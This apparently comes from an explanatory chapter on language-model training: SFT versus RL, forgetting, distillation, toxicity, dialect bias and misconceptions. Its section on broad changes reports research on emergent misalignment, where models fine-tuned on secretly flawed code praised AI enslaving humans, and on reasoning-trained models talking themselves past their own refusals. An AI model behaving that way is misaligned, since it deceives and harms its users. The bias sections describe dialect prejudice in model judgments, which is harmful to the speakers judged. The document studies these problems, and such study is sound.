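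In DAgger, the remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues, the learner acts and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action. The learner then trains on all the labels collected so far, and the process repeats. The extra penalty now grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the largest penalty one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. Doing this for a language model would require a person to repeatedly read the model's flawed, unfinished answers and supply the next word.

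Fortunately, the T² bound is not the last word on ordinary imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with the cross-entropy loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that the expected shortfall is at most a constant times

R × log|Π| / n,

where R is the highest possible score for a whole answer, |Π| is the number of different behaviours that the model could represent and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the answer does not appear.

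The two results are compatible because they start from different quantities. Ross and Bagnell start from the error rate per step, and they have to allow for the possibility that a rate of 0.1% means a departure from the expert in up to 10% of 100-step answers. Foster and colleagues directly bound the share of whole answers that contain any departure. They can do this because the total cross-entropy loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

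Their result assumes that the same weights serve every position, as they do in a language model, and that the model can represent the expert exactly. In their experiments, the learner had the same architecture as the expert. Longer runs were no harder to imitate on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, but on a task of closing open brackets in the right order, errors grew with length. The complexity of the network required to produce correct sequences also grew on that task.

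A language model cannot represent all the processes that produced the web, and a small model cannot fully represent a stronger teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such cases, if the best model available has a squared distance of ε² from the true distribution, next-token training can produce one whose squared distance is about ε² times the length of the answer. In the worst case, every loss that adds up separate terms for each token has this problem. Better methods exist in theory, but they need an impractical amount of computation. Exposure bias is thus mainly a problem for models that are too weak to represent what they imitate.

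### Does SFT only memorise?

Even a model that imitates its demonstrations perfectly may fail when the task changes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this on two tasks with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which can read both text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used directions such as "slightly left". The prompt stated the rules each time.

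The researchers first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from the same point with either RL or more SFT. The table shows results under the new rules, in per cent. The navigation results are single-step accuracy.

| Task under new rules | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
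| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The demonstrations explain much of the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. They all followed the training rules, so the model could lower its loss without using the rules in the prompt. The RL reward also depended only on the training rules, so RL didn't require the model to use the prompt's rules either. A likely reason SFT and RL had different results is that the starting model could already follow the new rules to some extent, and RL changed it less.

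*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments on the same card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, varying the instructions during SFT let the model follow new ones. Demonstrations with reasoning steps helped with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL.

In Chu's RL runs, the model could also revise its answer after feedback from a checking program, and allowing more revisions improved generalisation. The runs still needed SFT first to make the format of the model's answers stable enough for RL to work.

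### Forgetting and distance from the original model

SFT can also damage skills that a model already has. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of SFT and RL settings for each. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the RL models kept far more of their performance on six unrelated tests. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics.

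Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and some are closer to the original model than others. Suppose a model has to answer "What is 2 + 2?", and "4" and "four" both count as correct. The table compares two ways the model could become fully correct, and the last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

| Model | "4" | "four" | Wrong answer | Divergence |
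|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 6% | 40% | 0 |
| Closest correct model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.51 |
| SFT on "four" only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.81 |

RL reinforces correct answers that the model already writes, so the model tends to end near the second row. If it ended up always answering "4", the divergence would still be only 0.62. SFT trains the model to match the demonstrations, even if it already had a good way to say the same thing.

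Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task predicted the amount of forgetting. They computed the divergence by averaging over the original model's answers, which swaps the roles of the two models in the table. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in a small image classifier, and 71% in the language models.

The researchers also ran a cleaner test with the classifier, which had to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They calculated the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions and used them for SFT. The resulting classifier forgot less than the one trained with RL. A classifier trained with SFT on labels from an RL-trained classifier forgot about as much as one trained with RL directly. These results are strong evidence that forgetting depends more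 on the training data than on the loss, at least in a network this small.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that correct demonstrations can cause forgetting through style alone. In their simple model, each answer has several equivalent wordings, and a teacher whose answers are always correct prefers some of them. SFT adjusts the weights to match these preferences. Because the same weights also determine the meaning of the answer, the adjustment can turn correct answers to an earlier task into wrong ones. RL scores only the meaning, so it does not train the model toward particular wordings. The proof covers a linear classifier and one pattern of preferences, so it does not establish how often this forgetting happens.

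However, RL doesn't always protect old skills. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. After SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen3-14B improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Qwen3-32B is from the same family as Qwen3-14B, so its answers were probably closer to what Qwen3-14B would have written.

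### Longer training, better data and stronger models

Cheng's SFT runs lasted one and a half epochs, which may have been too few. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces, all ending in a correct answer. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little on other tasks and got worse on some. Most scores on the other tasks recovered with further training and were above the original model's after eight epochs. Testing only the early checkpoint would have led to the conclusion that SFT doesn't generalise.

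Repetition helped here. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a GPQA score of 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. O'Neill's team had found fresh examples more useful than repeated ones, but its business answers were much shorter than these traces and probably easier to learn. In Ren's experiments, clear overfitting appeared only with 16 epochs of training at a high learning rate that never decreased.

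The data mattered at least as much. The table gives scores in per cent after training on different datasets.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
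| Number game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The number game Countdown is much like the card game on which Chu and colleagues saw SFT fail. In Ren and colleagues' study, however, training on Countdown improved the model's performance in competition mathematics, programming and science. They think the model learned general procedures from the traces, such as checking a result and backtracking from a dead end. Such traces also reduce the mismatch described at the start of this section, because they contain mistakes followed by corrections.

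Weaker models benefited less. Some wrote longer answers without getting more of them right, as if they had copied the length of the reasoning but not the method. The gains in the table are over the original model, not over RL. The traces came from Qwen3-32B, which had already been trained with RL.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons of SFT and RL had given RL more data. In their RL run, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, whereas SFT usually gets one correct answer per problem. RL raised the model's average on mathematics from 42.7 to 50.9 and its average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer for each of about 15,000 problems roughly matched RL on mathematics but scored lower on the other tests.

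They then increased the SFT data in steps:

- With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the other tests.
- With another 98,000 or so incorrect answers, for a total of about 138,000, it equalled RL.
- With a mixture of the same size, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, it did better than RL.

Surprisingly, incorrect answers helped. Hou and colleagues suggest this is because many contain correct intermediate steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rarer solution methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on other tasks.

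About 124,000 answers in the winning mixture came from a model that had already been trained with RL. The result therefore shows that SFT can transfer what a model learned through RL, and even improve on it slightly with help from another model. It does not show that a developer could have skipped RL. The result is consistent with Shenfeld's finding that SFT on an RL-trained model's output causes no more forgetting than RL does.

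Some of the difference between the averages may be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, guessing should score about 10%. In the smaller SFT experiments, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, the one trained on the RL model's answers scored 19.4%, and the RL model itself scored 45.7%. The 1.1% score is well below chance, probably because the scoring program could not find an answer in the expected form rather than because the model had forgotten nearly everything.

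### A teacher for the model's own text

RL uses the model's own text, but one score for a long answer contains little information. SFT gives a signal at every token, but on someone else's text. On-policy distillation combines the two. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads it and calculates at each position what it would have written next. Training minimises

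Σₜ Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

where t runs over the positions in the student's answer, k runs over the vocabulary, and p and q are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at that position.

Suppose the student is computing 17 × 23 and writes "17 × 3 = 41" instead of 51. RL would score the whole solution 0 without indicating where it went wrong. In on-policy distillation, the student might give "41" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.001. The logarithm of their ratio is 6.4, while at most other positions it is close to zero, so training concentrates on the error. At the next position, the teacher's probabilities also provide a target for how to continue after the mistake. This is essentially DAgger with a model in place of the human expert, which makes it practical to label every token.

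The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, directly compares RL with on-policy distillation. The team applied each method separately to an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on teachers' answers.

| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Followed by RL | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
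| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced a better model than RL in a tenth of the GPU hours, and unlike RL, it also increased the share of problems the model could solve at all. The GPU hours don't include training the teacher, which a frontier developer would first have to build by other means.

Self-distillation works without a stronger model. The teacher is a copy of the student that has extra information in its prompt, such as an expert's solution. The student answers without this information and learns from the copy's probabilities. Kaplan's method for protecting old facts is also called self-distillation, but its frozen copy has no extra information and only limits how much the model changes.

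A developer can also rewrite the demonstrations and keep ordinary SFT. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) start from an expert's answer and repeatedly propose changes to it. They reject any version that loses the correct result or the essential content, and favour versions that are more probable under the original model. In the example of 2 + 2, this would change many of the "four" demonstrations to "4", which moves the data towards the second row of the table. On chemistry problems, models trained with SFT on the rewritten answers learned the new task better than models trained with self-distillation, and kept more of their earlier abilities. Dynamic Fine-Tuning also reduces the influence of improbable text, but it changes the loss instead of the data. Yu and colleagues describe another approach in which a stronger model corrects only the faulty steps.

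These methods are most useful when the model rarely finds a correct answer by itself. RL then provides little training signal, but the model can still learn from an expert's solution.

### Broad changes from narrow demonstrations

SFT can also generalise much further than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contain no opinions and no advice outside programming. Yet when asked open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave harmful advice. On eight questions chosen for the main test, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The effect was weaker in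 the open models they tested.

In a control experiment, the assistant gave the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. SFT normally counts only the assistant's tokens in the loss, so the two models learned to produce the same text in response to different requests. A plausible explanation for the different results is that making the assistant generally willing to harm its users raises the probability of secretly flawed code in all 6,000 examples at once. When the user has asked for flawed code, a helpful assistant would write it anyway, so no such change is needed.

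Well-meant demonstrations can also have harmful side effects. Training on Ren's long mathematical traces made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In their reasoning, the models justified complying, for instance by deciding that an answer was "for educational purposes". Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning increased compliance much less. The habit of working around obstacles, which helped with science and programming, may also have helped the models work around their own refusals.

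On-policy training does not protect a model if the score rewards bad behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI produced the same kind of broad misalignment by using RL to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. They also found internal activity patterns corresponding to a misaligned persona, and strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the models' behaviour. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples realigned it.

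## Toxicity and bias learned from web text

A model can also learn harmful behaviour before fine-tuning, from the web text used in pretraining. Toxicity here means insults, threats, slurs and similar text. Bias means treating people differently because of the group they seem to belong to.

### What the web contains

Developers usually start from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl's most frequent domains in December 2025 included Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and the European Union's official site. Nearly half of each month's pages are usually in English. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

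Only a small share of this text is toxic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) automatically classified 3 million pages and labelled 4.1% of Common Crawl as toxic, over half of it for sexual content. The shares in two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb, were 2.1% and 3.9%. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found that 4.3% of the text used to train GPT-2 was toxic, although OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 4,000 of the documents had appeared on a white nationalist forum that Reddit later banned.

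A small share of a huge dataset is still a lot of text. If 2% of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train the largest K2-Horizon model were toxic, that would be about 300 billion tokens, more than ten times the number that counted in the loss when Amazon's group fine-tuned Rufus-Air.

Some kinds of ordinary writing are rare in major datasets. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research in which African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents. More than 30 million people speak this dialect, which has its own consistent grammar.

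### Scoring toxicity automatically

Nobody can read billions of pages, so for years researchers relied on Perspective API, a free Google service that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Toxic text here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that may drive people out of a discussion. Gehman's team judged 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2 themselves, and agreed with the service on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts.

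Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and collected its faults:

- It scores a text without knowing who is speaking to whom. It has flagged replies that argue against hate, and slurs that members of a group use among themselves.
- An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because the sentence named an identity.
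- It reads only the first 501 characters.
- Google retrained it without announcing every change. When researchers scored the same prompts again with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by almost half, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed too.

Gehman and colleagues treat the scores as probabilities, but Google set the scale on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. In a collection where only 2% are toxic, a score of 0.9 means a probability of about 16% (odds of 9 × 2/98, or 0.18). Counting every document that scores above 0.5 as toxic could therefore overstate how much toxic text a web corpus contains.

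Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to repeat measurements that depend on the API.

### Copying and association

The simpler way for a model to learn toxicity is to copy it directly from web text. Hostile web pages tend to continue with more hostile text, so a model that predicts them well learns to follow one insult with another.

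The other route is statistical association, which doesn't require any hostile pages. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences in which a pronoun refers to a nurse, and the pronoun is "she" in 900 of them. None of the sentences states that nurses are women, and each may be true. The loss is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 90%. If the developer then has the model always write its most probable token, it will write "she" every time, so the finished assistant is more skewed than its data. Removing toxic pages before training would not remove any of these sentences.

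Similarly, a model can learn associations with a way of writing. If people often imitate a dialect on web pages to make fun of its speakers, the model will connect the dialect's grammar with the traits the jokes attribute to those speakers.

### What RealToxicityPrompts found

In the best-known test of copying, from 2020, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale. They cut each sentence in half and had GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of a model called CTRL continue the first half. Each model wrote 25 continuations per half-sentence, each up to 20 tokens long.

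When the first half was toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 82% and 90%. When it was harmless, the chance was still between 44% and 60%, with GPT-3 at 50%. None of these models had been through SFT on demonstrations of a helpful assistant.

The 50% figure is the share of harmless prompts for which GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not the share of all continuations that were toxic. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, only 2.7% of continuations would need to be toxic to reach 50%.

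The harmless prompts were also riskier than ordinary text. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 22,000 of the first halves did, so more than a third of the harmless prompts must come from full sentences that Perspective rated toxic. Some stopped at an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", where an insult is a fairly likely continuation, so a model that imitated web text perfectly would sometimes write one.

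Banning a list of offensive words hardly helped, lowering GPT-2's toxicity rate on harmless prompts from 48% to 43%. Further pretraining on non-toxic pages lowered it to 23%, so later training can reduce toxicity without eliminating it.

### How newer models do

Fine-tuned models now do much better on harmless prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on a related set of prompts. The table gives the paper's "probability of toxicity".

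| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These percentages are more likely to be the share of cases with toxic output than average scores, which is what the paper calls them. A model can't average 98.8% if its expected maximum score is 0.84, as the paper reports. The differences between the pretrained and fine-tuned models are still large enough to be informative.

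Results for fine-tuned models depend heavily on the prompts. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo gave toxic responses to 0.6% of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four small fine-tuned models gave toxic responses to between 34% and 40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups that the researchers used as a stress test. In a small test in *TriEval* (2026), Claude Haiku and three open models refused every openly hostile request, such as one for a message telling someone they are worthless. A fine-tuned model can refuse a request for abuse and still continue a hostile passage. Most of these models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest assistants.

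### What changed in InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for the most biased output possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. It had become better at following instructions about how to write, including harmful ones.

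InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Winogender uses sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. CrowS-Pairs pairs a sentence that expresses a stereotype with a similar one that doesn't. These results are for the model after RLHF, so they don't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

The loss helps explain why a small set of demonstrations changes a model's style more easily than its associations. Suppose all 13,000 InstructGPT demonstrations are polite, and adopting a polite style lowers the loss by 2 nats on each. That one general change lowers the total loss by 26,000 nats. Suppose also that 12 of the demonstrations mention a nurse with a pronoun, six with "she" and six with "he". A model that starts at 90% for "she" lowers its loss by an average of 0.51 nats per mention by moving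 to 50%, or about 6 nats in total. Training therefore pushes thousands of times harder towards politeness than towards balanced pronouns.

The model would also need separate examples for surgeons, welders and every other job. If the people writing the demonstrations also use "she" nine times in ten, training won't weaken the association. By contrast, the model already learned a polite style in pretraining, so the demonstrations only have to make it the usual one, as Zhou and colleagues proposed for style in general.

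### Prejudice under polite answers

The clearest evidence for this difference comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same speaker in two dialects and judge the speaker's character. They gave a model either a tweet in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its standard English equivalent with "I am". Without mentioning race, they then asked the model what a person who says this tends to be like.

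For a trait x, such as "lazy", they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the word:

score(x) = average over tweet pairs of log [p(x | African American English) / p(x | standard English)].

If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

One study of dialect prejudice tested twelve versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The traits that GPT-2 and two other early models associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. In invented trials where the only evidence was a single text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard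 English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Tests with Appalachian English and misspelled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't fully explain the results.

When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the answers were much more favourable. The table shows the average favourability of the leading traits, on a scale from −2 to 2, for GPT-3 and for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

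| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shows text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row improved significantly and the second did not. Larger models also understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that developers know about open racism and train against it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

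### Tests of more recent models

The prejudice persists in models newer than those in that study. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. The table shows how many percentage points the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

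| Question | Average change | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

With names, by contrast, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by 3 points on average, although 18 of them also rated the same people as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers trained against discrimination by name because it is easy to detect. If so, training data that directly addresses one association can change it while leaving related ones unchanged. The dialect experiment used only 35 text pairs, and Törnberg created the dialect versions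 by applying a list of known features.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 real tweets and their standard English translations for 12 traits. The models rated standard English more favourably when given one tweet at a time, and the gap was generally larger when they were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference in ratings, relative to its spread, was 52% larger in the side-by-side comparison. Employers who use a model to rank applicants would be asking it to make this kind of comparison.

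One of their findings seems to contradict Hofmann's. In side-by-side comparisons, telling DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any text in the dialect. A model may have learned to describe a group favorably when it is named without learning to judge its members' writing fairly.

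The team also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard one. This corrected the bias only partly. For single tweets, the difference shrank for half of the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

Haq and Saldías asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused when the request was in African American English. Their answers to the dialect requests were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text but also more negative. However, the dialect request began with "Yo" and asked for help, while the standard English one was a bare instruction, so informality may explain part of the difference. Fewer refusals also don't rule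 out bias against the person asking.

### Bias from the people who write the answers

Demonstrations can add biases of their own. InstructGPT, for example, learned from only about 40 contractors, who worked almost entirely in English. If the public is evenly divided on a question, there is a 27% chance that at least 24 of 40 randomly chosen people take the same side. A model that copies their answers would then favour that side by at least 60 to 40.

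OpenAI had screened the contractors, so they weren't a random group either. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't represent everyone the model affects. A second group of contractors, who had written none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This is some evidence that the model hadn't simply learned the tastes of 40 people, but the second group came from the same suppliers.

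Writers also follow instructions, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that clients and project managers often decide which values the data should favour. Hiring a more varied group of writers therefore helps less if they all have to follow the same guidelines.

Later stages of training can strengthen such preferences. Haq and Saldías report that *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower. RL with these reward models would steer an assistant away from the dialect.

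Demonstrations can still be biased when models write or select them. If a developer used one of Törnberg's 19 models to keep only answers with a professional tone, the model could remove nearly every answer in African American English from the dataset.

### Bias or accurate description?

People disagree about which associations a developer should remove. Some argue for keeping them because a model should describe the world as it is. If 90% of the nurses in a country are women, a model that assumes an even split is wrong about that country, and a hospital planning for maternity leave needs the true figure. A model also has to know about prejudice to warn a job applicant about it. Correction can also overshoot. Törnberg's models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names by almost 8 points in otherwise identical texts.

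One reason to remove learned biases is that web text does not represent the population as a whole. Reddit users, whose votes selected the pages used to train GPT-2, are more often male than the general population. Even a correct group average is a poor guide to one applicant, who may be nothing like the rest of the group. Törnberg adds that classification systems help maintain the social differences they record, and a model can repeat the same small preference in millions of decisions.

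Much of this disagreement is about what the model is being asked to do. If someone asks how juries treat speakers of African American English, a model that predicts a higher conviction rate may be accurately describing prejudice. Convicting those speakers more often is indefensible if the model is giving the verdict, because a dialect is not evidence of a crime. Cross-entropy training teaches the association without indicating which use is acceptable.

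Ratings of how educated a speaker sounds are a harder case. Törnberg argues that the lower rating has no linguistic basis, since both versions of a text have the same content. However, dialect and years of schooling may be correlated in the population. A researcher estimating averages might want the model to use that correlation, but a job applicant would have good reason to object.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred to continue tweets in standard English even when the tweets began in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". This preference overrides the user's own voice and poorly predicts how the tweet continues, so there are two reasons to reduce it. Part of the preference may come from the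 test itself, because a Google model wrote the standard English versions and machine-written text is often easier for another model to predict. The researchers reduced the preference by adjusting the models' internal activity while they ran. This worked about twice as well as the best of the alternatives they tried, which included fine-tuning.

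## False statements, copied and invented

Web text also contains false claims, and a model can learn to repeat them. For example, a model may answer that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis if that claim appears on many of the pages it was trained on. A model can also invent a birthday for someone whose birthday appears nowhere in its training text. Training on more accurate text would correct the answer about knuckles but would not prevent the invented birthday.

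### Repeating popular misconceptions

Cross-entropy loss depends on how often each claim appears in the training data, not on whether it is true. Suppose that 70 of every 100 web passages about knuckle cracking contain the false claim that it causes arthritis, and the other 30 contain the true claim that it doesn't. A model that has no information about the subject and gives each claim a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives the false claim 70% and the true claim 30% has a lower loss of 0.61 nats.

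Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested in *TruthfulQA* whether better models repeat more misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. To get 437 of these, they tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without this check.

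An answer counted as true if it contained no false statement, so "No comment" counted as true. The researchers therefore also rated whether each answer was informative. The table gives results in per cent.

| Who answered | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37 | 14 | 59 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 20 | 18 | 79 |
| The same model, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58 | 21 | 42 |
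| A person with internet access | 94 | 87 | 6 |

The larger model was less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The smallest model was more truthful partly because it gave uninformative answers like this one. The larger model gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative, but also many more that could mislead someone.

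Lin and colleagues had filtered questions against the largest GPT-3, so that model was bound to do badly on them. But the filtering does not explain the whole trend, because the average truth score also fell on the 380 unfiltered questions, from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models, also became less truthful with size. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions was not the problem.

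The trend soon reversed. Among the largest versions of three newer models, truthfulness rose with size again:

- DeepMind had filtered the pretraining data for Gopher more heavily, favouring high-quality and scientific sources.
- OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human feedback.
- Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if its prompt always asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without this step, the larger versions were again less truthful.

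The gains from size alone were tiny. If InstructGPT's trend continued in a straight line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 95% for a person. Changes in data and training helped much more.

TruthfulQA is now less prominent. It was not among the ten benchmarks used on popular leaderboards that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. A high score today would be weak evidence that a model avoids other misconceptions.

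### Learning which sources to trust

Next-token prediction can still teach a model to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, because the earlier text in a passage often shows what kind of source it came from. Suppose a quarter of the passages about knuckles come from medical reference works, where 10% make the false claim, and the rest come from forums, where 90% do. Overall, 70% of the passages make the claim. A model that recognises the source can lower its loss from 0.61 to 0.33 nats, so training rewards it for learning the difference.

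The loss does not indicate which source is right, so a developer has to steer the model towards the kind of answer found in reference works, for instance with a prompt or further training. The prompt in the table nearly tripled GPT-3's share of true answers, but mostly by making the model non-committal. The share that were both true and informative rose by only 3 points. Research that Kalai and colleagues cite gives better evidence that models learn more about reliability than their answers show. In that research, a model's internal activity helped predict whether its statements were accurate.

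A false claim can do damage even if it makes up a tiny share of the dataset, because its share of the text on its own subject matters most. Few pages discuss a rare drug, so a few false ones can outnumber the accurate ones. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues reported that training on text with a very small share of medical misinformation made models give more harmful answers, and that standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the problem. A benchmark that asks a few questions on each of many subjects can easily miss errors on one of them.

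### Why accurate text still leads to errors

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave a term from statistics, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a group-buying scheme. All three were wrong, and none responded with "I don't know." The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of their argument.

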